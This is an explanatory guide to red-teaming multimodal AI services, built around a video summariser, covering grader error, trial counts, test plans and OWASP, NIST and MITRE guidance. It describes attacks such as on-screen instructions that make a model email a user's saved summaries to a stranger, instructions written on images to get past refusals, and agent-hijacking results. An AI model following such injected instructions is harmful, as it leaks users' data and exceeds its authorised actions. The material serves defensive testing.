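Kumar and colleagues used one language model, GPT-4.1, to decide whether each answer was inappropriate. They don't report checking its decisions against human ratings. A single automated grader is inexpensive and applies the same instructions to every answer, but it can also repeat the same mistake throughout a study. GPT-4.1 didn't test whether technical instructions would work, so a 75% success rate on weapons requests doesn't mean that 75% of the answers would help someone make a weapon.

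Grading errors matter most when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose a grader misses 10% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If the true rate is 75%, it reports about 69%, which is close enough for many purposes. If the true rate is 2%, it reports

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7%,

more than three times the true figure. To correct for this, a team can have people check a random sample of the answers the model flagged and another of those it passed.

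Testers can often score prompt injection tests without judging the model's answer. In Anthropic's browser test, a program checks whether the injected action took place. This is more objective than rating harm, but the program can detect only the actions its developers anticipated. Setup mistakes can also spoil a test, even when the grader is reliable. Gray Swan found that some runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier cards had allowed the models to reason before answering, and Anthropic corrected the results.

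Van Doren and Ford recommend reporting how often a model refuses as well as how harmful its answers are when it doesn't. If two models each give 10 harmful answers to 100 prompts, both have a 10% attack success rate. But if one refuses 80 of those prompts and the other refuses none, half of the first model's answers are harmful, compared with 10% of the second's. A tester should also send harmless requests in every modality, since a model could score perfectly on image attacks by refusing every image.

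### Crashes and delays go uncounted

These exercises rarely report resource exhaustion or unexpected errors. Van Doren and Ford's raters scored only harm. Kumar and colleagues sorted answers into 12 categories, which include several kinds of refusal but no crash or timeout. Anthropic's injection tests measure whether the model followed the attacker's instruction. In one place, the card gives a percentage of the requests "that received a valid response", but not how many requests failed to get one or why.

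What red teamers record explains much of this. They usually send prompts through a public interface and save the text that comes back. If a request fails, their software may resend it, which hides the fault. An image that crashes a server twice and is refused on the third attempt would then count as a success for the safeguards.

With little extra effort, testers could also save the error code, response time, number of output tokens and number of retries for each request. For Van Doren and Ford's 2,904 requests, these records could have shown whether any of the 363 image prompts caused unusual delays or errors on one of the four services. This wouldn't replace fuzzing, because ordinary red-team prompts are unlikely to trigger a decoder flaw, but it would catch some of the faults that those prompts already trigger.

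## How a test programme is planned, run and reported

A test programme sets out in advance which failures to look for, at which stages, how to recognise them, what data to record and when to stop. Saving error codes and response times, for example, takes a red team very little effort, but someone has to ask for them before the exercise starts. Several organisations publish advice on planning tests, but little of it is specific to video, so anyone testing a video service has to adapt it.

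### Microsoft's experience and a critique of red teaming

By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) advises testers to start with the harm a product could do and work backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. It also recommends trying simple attacks first and attacking the whole system, since the model is usually only one component.

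In one case from the paper, a video-processing application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, so a malicious video file could make the server send requests inside its own network. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an environment without network access. In another case, a vision model usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the testers wrote the instructions on an image. The paper doesn't give success rates for these cases or list tests for each kind of media, so other teams can copy the approach but still have to write their own test plan.

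*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that most AI red teaming is too narrow because it looks for flaws in a finished model. The paper recommends that red teams examine seven stages, from the first decision to use AI to the system's retirement. For a video summariser, that would include asking at the design stage whether it needs to send email.

The criticism from Majumdar and colleagues fits exercises in which raters judged only the model's answers. It fits Microsoft's work less well, because Microsoft's team was testing application security in 2021 and later found the FFmpeg flaw. Majumdar and colleagues don't measure how many serious flaws the narrower tests miss, and they acknowledge that some methods from ordinary cybersecurity may not transfer to AI.

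### Guidance from OWASP, NIST and MITRE

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, has the most detailed procedure. Its *AI security testing* recommends sending attacks through the same interface as real requests, so that the usual filters run, and pairing each attack with an automatic check for success. Testers should repeat each attack and include harmless inputs.

For attacks that mislead a model, OWASP suggests using similarity scores or decibel limits to restrict how far the tester may alter an image, recording or video. The limits should reflect what an attacker could do. For example, someone who can only stand in front of a low-resolution camera can't make precise changes to individual pixels. OWASP's two examples for prompt injection are a typed question and a support ticket containing white text on a white background, so testers have to devise equivalents for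 speech and video frames.

A companion chapter, OWASP's *Input threats*, includes evasion, prompt injection and resource exhaustion, which correspond roughly to three of the four failures that a media tester looks for. The fourth, crashes and memory corruption, mostly belongs to conventional security testing, which OWASP covers elsewhere. A team that followed only the AI chapters could therefore leave out decoder fuzzing.

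In August, OWASP (2026) also published a new edition of its Top 10 risks for applications that use language models. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP analysed real incidents for the first time. Prompt injection ranked first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it wouldn't have made the list if OWASP had ranked risks by recorded incidents alone. OWASP says teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. Excessive agency, which includes giving a model more tools or permissions than it needs, rose from sixth to third. Unbounded consumption, which includes resource exhaustion, rose from tenth to sixth.

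*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US standards agency NIST, provides a shared vocabulary for attacks and defences. NIST is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes this project, which was still in development in October 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the US government's new official term for all AI. The five proposed use cases cover assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents and developers, but none is specific to media. A summariser that can send email would probably fall under single agents.

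MITRE, a US research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) describes an edition with 66 techniques and a new rating for the evidence behind each one. A rating of "feasible" means that researchers have shown the technique to work in an academic setting. The catalogue had grown to 84 techniques by November 2025, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. Microsoft's team uses ATLAS labels for attacks on models, and labelled the FFmpeg flaw with a code from CWE, a standard list of software weaknesses. These labels make findings easier to compare, but the tester still has to choose the number of trials and the pass mark.

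MITRE is also preparing software that runs attack scenarios automatically. The first ones include prompt injection against company chatbots, MITRE (2026) reports.

### Which duties are legally binding?

NIST describes its guidelines on attacks as voluntary, and OWASP and MITRE have no power to make law. But the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to carry out and document adversarial tests. A company that builds a summariser on someone else's model wouldn't normally have this duty.

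The EU's data protection law is more likely to apply to the summariser, because many uploaded videos show identifiable people. It requires organisations, where appropriate, to have a process for regularly testing the security measures that protect personal data. Neither law prescribes a specific test for video. Other duties depend on where the service operates and what its customers use the summaries for, so the team should ask a lawyer before setting the scope.

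### From 120 possible tests to 67

Suppose a service accepts videos of up to ten minutes and 500 MB. It samples one frame per second, transcribes the speech, copies the subtitles and sends the results to a hosted model, which writes a summary. The model can also read the user's saved summaries and send email. Working backwards from harm, as Microsoft's team recommends, the worst outcomes include these:

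- A stranger's video makes the model email the user's saved summaries to the stranger.
- A file stops the server or lets an attacker run commands on it.
- The summary leaves out something important, and the user relies on it.

To find the ways these could happen, the team crosses five inputs (frames, on-screen text, sound, subtitles and metadata) with the six pipeline stages and four kinds of failure. This gives

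5 × 6 × 4 = 120 cells,

and each cell is a possible test. "Sound, decoding, exhaustion", for example, covers recordings that fill the server's memory when the decoder expands them. The stage is the one that contains the fault, even if the user notices the result later.

The team can first remove 28 impossible cells. Fifteen of these involve fetching or decoding. Fetching doesn't open the file, so it can't cause confusion, and neither stage involves a model that could follow an instruction. The other 13 involve metadata. This service uses metadata only to time and select frames, and discards titles and descriptions, so metadata can't carry an instruction to the model or cause a fault in the last three stages.

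The team can then merge cells that would need the same test. Fetching handles the file as a single block, so its ten remaining cells become two. On-screen text is decoded as part of the picture, and resizing it takes the same memory as resizing the rest of the frame, so five more cells duplicate those for frames. The output checks receive only what the model wrote, whatever the input, so 16 cells become four.

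| Stage | Cells | Impossible | Merged | Left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fetching | 20 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Decoding | 20 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| Selection and resizing | 20 | 1 | 2 | 17 |
| Extraction or encoding | 20 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Generation | 20 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Output checks and actions | 20 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 120 | 28 | 25 | 67 |

Some cells are marked "impossible" because of what the developers believe about their service, for example that metadata doesn't reach the model. A tester can check this by putting an unusual word in a video's title field and asking the model for the title. If the model's answer includes the word, metadata does reach it, and the cells ruled out by that belief go back on the list.

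The model's abilities also affect which tests are worth running. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of a small model that can't read encoded instructions, so testing it with them would waste effort. If the speech recogniser supports only English, the team can postpone testing commands in other languages until it supports them.

### Ranking the cells by reach and harm

The team can rank the 67 cells by scoring each from 1 to 3 for reach and again for harm. For reach, 3 means anyone could cause the failure with a single video, 2 means the attacker needs many attempts or special knowledge, and 1 means the attacker needs the model's weights or a staff account. For harm, 3 means a leak of private data, control of the server or an outage for all users, 2 means a misleading summary or a delay for other users, and 1 means the failure affects only the attacker's own request.

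Sorting the cells by harm and then by reach is better than multiplying the two scores. With multiplication, an error that anyone can cause but that affects only their own request would score 3, the same as a server takeover by someone with a staff account. OWASP similarly warns against dismissing severe outcomes just because they rarely occur in tests.

An on-screen instruction that causes an email leak scores 3 for harm. It also scores 3 for reach, because the attacker only has to get the user to summarise a video. An adversarial patch that lengthens answers might score 2 for harm and 1 for reach, since the published attack on video models needed the model's weights.

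### Eight tests for the example service

The next table contains eight of the 67 cells. Together they cover all five inputs, six stages and four failures, so they aren't just the eight with the highest scores. The numbers suit the example service, and another team would choose its own.

| Cell | Test | Oracle: the test fails if... | Stopping rule | Owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Whole file, fetching, exhaustion | Send files just under and just over 500 MB | The server stores more than 500 MB before rejecting the larger file | Two files for each upload route | Security specialist |
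| 2. Frames, decoding, unexpected error | Fuzz the exact decoder version in use | AddressSanitizer reports an error, or the decoder crashes or hangs | 72 hours without reaching new code | Media specialist |
| 3. Metadata, selection, exhaustion | Give frames increasingly false durations | The sampler asks for more than 600 frames | The largest duration the format can store, or 80% of the memory limit | Media specialist |
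| 4. Frames, selection, confusion | Insert a four-second clip at a random point | Fewer than three of its frames reach the model | 100 videos | Media specialist |
| 5. Sound, extraction, confusion | Play known sentences with various accents and background noises | The transcript gets the key word wrong | 300 recordings from 30 speakers | Model specialist |
| 6. On-screen text, generation, injection | Show an instruction to email a saved summary to a test address | The test mail server receives a message for that address | 300 different videos | Model specialist |
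| 7. Subtitles, generation, exhaustion | Keep doubling the length of the subtitles | The answer exceeds its token cap, or a second account waits twice as long as usual | The first failure, the longest track allowed or the spending limit | Model specialist |
| 8. Model output, actions, injection | Send email requests straight to the mail tool, without using the model | The tool sends mail to an address the user hasn't approved | One permitted and one forbidden request for each rule | Security specialist |

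Double's scripts can make some of these files, such as those with false timestamps or long subtitles. The team needs recordings of real people for test 5. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) warns that synthetic speech leaves out important features of real recordings, such as tone, accents, interruptions and background noise.

Stopping rules depend on the purpose of the test. In test 8, the mail tool is ordinary software that should make the same decision every time, so one request that a rule allows and one that it forbids may be enough. Test 6 needs many trials because the model's answers vary. When a tester is searching for an input that works, OWASP recommends continuing until the tester has put in as much effort as the expected attacker could and would. That means a longer search for an attacker with several free days than for a bored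 user with ten minutes.

Each test also needs ordinary inputs as controls, such as phone videos, silent films, recordings with a variable frame rate and lectures with subtitles in several languages. For test 6, a good control is a lecture whose last slide shows the speaker's email address. The model may mention the address in the summary but shouldn't send an email to it. Another control is a user's request to email a summary to a colleague, which the service should carry out.

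### Recognising each kind of failure

The easiest way to detect confusion is to plant a known fact in the video, such as a green umbrella that appears for four seconds. For videos without an answer key, the tester can compare two copies that should produce the same summary, such as an MP4 and an MKV with the same contents. If only one summary mentions a fire, at least one of them is wrong or incomplete. Summarising the first copy several times helps show whether the file format caused the difference or the model's answers vary between runs.

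The best evidence of injection is usually an action outside the model. In OWASP's support-ticket example, the test checks whether the model retrieves a password and then uses any tool that sends data out. In the video service, the tester can put a made-up code in a false saved summary and search outgoing mail for that code. The model might reword or disguise the code, so the tester should also check every recipient's address.

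The team should set a threshold for resource exhaustion before the attack tests begin, based on ordinary use. For example, if 200 ordinary videos never need more than 1.2 GB of memory, the team might count anything above 2 GB as a failure. Unexpected errors are easier to define, but automatic restarts can hide them, so after each attack the tester should check the restart log and send an ordinary video to confirm that the service still works.

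Some runs are neither passes nor failures. If 40 of the 300 attack videos in test 6 don't upload properly, the model never receives their instructions, so the test has only 260 valid trials. The tester should report the other 40 separately and find out why the uploads failed.

An empty reply is particularly easy to misread. Dreadnode's *Multimodal Red Teaming*, the documentation for an automated testing tool, puts errors and refusals in separate categories, but it tells users of one speech model to treat an empty reply to a clearly harmful recording as a refusal. A fault in the audio software could also produce an empty reply. Testing a harmless recording with the same voice, length and format helps to distinguish a refusal from a fault.

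### Testing stages separately and together

Wang and colleagues recommend testing each safeguard alone and then in conditions like those of the real product. If two safeguards catch the same attacks, adding the second may provide no benefit. Suppose a filter misses 10% of videos with hidden instructions, and the model follows 20% of such instructions when the filter is off. If the two weaknesses are unrelated, the share that gets past both is

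0.10 × 0.20 = 2%.

But if the model follows every instruction that the filter misses, the share is 10%. In a test of the complete service with 300 videos, that would mean about 30 leaks instead of about 6.

The team should start with ordinary inputs. Otherwise, as OWASP points out, a tester can't distinguish a control that fails under attack from one that never worked. The team can then test individual stages. In test 4, the tester doesn't query the model and only checks which frames the sampler selected. In test 8, the tester bypasses the model, as OWASP recommends, because a rule that exists only in the model's instructions may not hold against injection.

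The team then repeats the attacks through the normal upload page. If the complete service fails, the earlier tests of individual stages help to locate the fault. If the service passes even though one stage failed on its own, another stage is protecting it. The report should identify that stage, because an engineer might otherwise remove the protection later to make the service faster.

### How many trials are enough?

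If no attack succeeds in n independent trials, the true success rate may still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate p at which a run with no successes would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For 100 trials, p is 2.95%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer, 3%, and is easier to remember.

For an attacker who can keep trying, suppose that each attempt has a 2% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is

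1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

The next table combines the two calculations. Its last column assumes that the true rate is at the upper bound.

| Trials, with no successes | 95% upper bound for one attempt | Chance of success within 50 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3.0% | 78% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

A clean result in 100 trials is therefore weak evidence that a service is safe if it lets attackers try 50 times. This is why test 6 uses 300 videos, and why its results still wouldn't justify removing the limit on email.

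These calculations require independent trials. If the team made only 10 attack videos and ran each 30 times, it would learn a lot about those 10 videos but much less about others. In the extreme case where each video either always works or never does, the 300 runs amount to 10 trials, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 26%. The 30 speakers in test 5 pose a similar problem, so the team should also report the results for each speaker.

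*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes tests in which an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet encountered instructions to carry out five malicious tasks. The attacks' average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. As in Anthropic's tests, the rise was far smaller than it would have been if the attempts were independent, because some tasks were much harder than others. NIST therefore recommends reporting each task separately. The tasks also differ in harm, so a low success rate for stealing a user's files matters more than a high rate for sending a harmless email.

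The upper bound also covers only the kinds of attack that the team tried, and more trials of those attacks won't show how well a new one would work. When NIST and the UK's AI Security Institute developed new attacks for the same model, the success rate rose from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81% for the strongest new one. They measured the new attacks on user tasks that they hadn't used to develop them, so the result wasn't specific to the development tasks.

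If some attacks succeed, the report should give a confidence interval with the estimated success rate. Three successes in 100 independent trials give an estimate of 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6% to 8.5%. The team should fix the number of trials beforehand, because testing until the rate looks acceptable tends to understate it.

### People and permission

The example needs at least three kinds of specialist. Media specialists know how codecs, timestamps and audio channels can go wrong. Security specialists know how an attacker could use a fault and how to contain the tests. Model specialists design the prompts, controls and repeated trials. On a small team, one person may do two of these jobs, but someone other than the service's developers should review the list of discarded cells, because the developers may share the mistaken belief that made a cell look impossible.

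The specialist who owns a test runs it and decides whether a failure is real, but may not be the right person to fix it. At Microsoft, the red team identifies risks and the product teams develop the fixes. Each serious finding therefore needs a named engineer to fix it and a deadline.

Specialists in other subjects may also have to judge the results. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that model graders work well for simple questions but are less reliable in fields such as medicine and cybersecurity. They also warn that testers may see a lot of disturbing material, and recommend letting them step away and providing mental health support. Test 4 avoids exposing testers to such material by using a green umbrella. If the service will be used to find violence, the team also needs some realistic footage, because a model that detects umbrellas may still miss a fight.

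Before testing starts, the service owner should give written permission that specifies the systems, accounts, dates and maximum load, and names someone who can stop the tests at any time. The hosted model belongs to another company, so the service owner's permission doesn't cover tests that might overload the model or break the provider's terms of use. For those tests, the team can ask the provider for permission or replace the hosted model with a local program that returns long answers.

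### Isolation, spending and disclosure

The tests should run on a separate copy of the service with dummy accounts, no customer data and a mail server that records messages without delivering them. Decoder tests also need a sandbox with no access keys or network connection.

Isolation can make a test less realistic. A test copy of the service with a different FFmpeg version, a smaller memory limit or a missing filter may fail where the real service would pass, or the reverse. OWASP recommends using the same model versions, prompts, tools, permissions and settings as in production. Wang and colleagues say the report should describe any important difference between the test environment and the real one.

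The team also needs a spending limit. At roughly 300 tokens per second of video, a two-minute video takes 36,000 tokens, so the 300 attack videos in test 6 and 300 controls would use about 21.6 million input tokens. Ten-minute videos would use five times as many. Exhaustion tests can cost far more because their purpose is to make the service do extra work. Billing alerts may arrive late, so the test program should also count requests and tokens and stop itself at the limit.

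A flaw found in FFmpeg or the hosted model may also affect other services. The plan should state who will contact the maintainers, how the team will store the test file, and when the team may publish. Majumdar and colleagues recommend standard report forms and coordination centres that pass reports to all affected companies. They also want safe harbour, a promise of protection for testers who act in good faith and follow the agreed rules.

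### What automated tools can replace

Software can automate most of the repetitive work. PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source framework, includes prompt collections, programs that convert prompts to other forms, automated attacks and scorers for several kinds of media. Dreadnode's tool can distort an image, recording or video, send it to a model and save the original, the altered version and the response together. A team can use such tools to run 300 trials overnight and repeat them after the next update.

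According to OWASP's review, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library, supports images, sound and video. But OWASP lists no denial-of-service tests for it or for three other libraries in the review, Armory, Foolbox and DeepSec. A team that relied on these four would need other tools for tests 1, 3 and 7, and a fuzzer for test 2.

Automated scoring can miss harm that comes from a combination of elements. When a model returns several kinds of media, Dreadnode's tool scores each one and uses the highest score for the whole trial. This works well if a model refuses in text but produces a harmful image anyway, but less well if each element seems safe on its own. Wang and colleagues point out that a sensitive image may be safe to create and save, and an email tool may have many safe uses, but sending the image to the wrong person is harmful. To detect this, a test has to record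 the image, the recipient and the action together.

People also have to decide which outcomes matter and investigate results that fit no category. In a study of gender bias in an image generator, Microsoft's team sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. The video team could similarly let software run the trials while people review all the failures and a random sample of the passes.

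### Reporting results and retesting after changes

A finding should contain enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. Suppose test 6 produces four forbidden emails in 300 valid trials. The report might then contain this entry:

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Result | 4 of 300 videos (1.3%; 95% interval about 0.4% to 3.4%) |
| Controls | 0 unwanted emails from 300 matching videos without the instruction |
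| Invalid runs | 12 failed uploads, replaced with new videos |
| Attacker's access | Can supply a video but can't see the model's reply |
| Versions | Model, prompt, FFmpeg, resizing library and mail tool |
| Evidence | Test files with their hashes, selected frames and mail log |
| Harm | Sends a saved summary to a stranger |
| Proposed fix | Let the mail tool send only to addresses that the user typed or approved |

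The report should also list the 59 cells the team didn't test and the reasons it discarded the others. OWASP treats gaps in coverage as findings, because readers might otherwise assume untested parts are safe.

After a fix, the team should repeat the failed test, the controls and the tests of nearby stages. Small samples can make a fix look better than it is. If successful attacks fall from 6 in 100 trials to 1 in 100, a difference at least that large would occur about 12% of the time even if the fix did nothing. A deterministic fix, such as a mail tool that refuses unapproved addresses, is easier to verify because test 8 can check the rule directly. Microsoft's team recommends several rounds of attack and repair and warns that a repair may introduce new risks.

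The tests to repeat after an update depend on which component changed. A new FFmpeg version affects tests 2, 3 and 4, while a new speech recogniser affects test 5. A new language model affects tests 6 and 7, and can make test 8 more important if it requests tools more often. If the resizing library changes, the team should repeat its tests for text that appears only after an image is shrunk. OWASP recommends running the tests at least before deployment and regularly afterwards, and updating the attacks as new methods appear.

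The provider of a hosted model may also change it without telling customers. The team can run 20 attack videos and 20 ordinary ones each week to look for sudden changes. This can reveal a major failure, but a small increase in risk would probably go unnoticed until the next full test, because even if all 20 attacks fail, the upper bound on the attack success rate is still about 14%.
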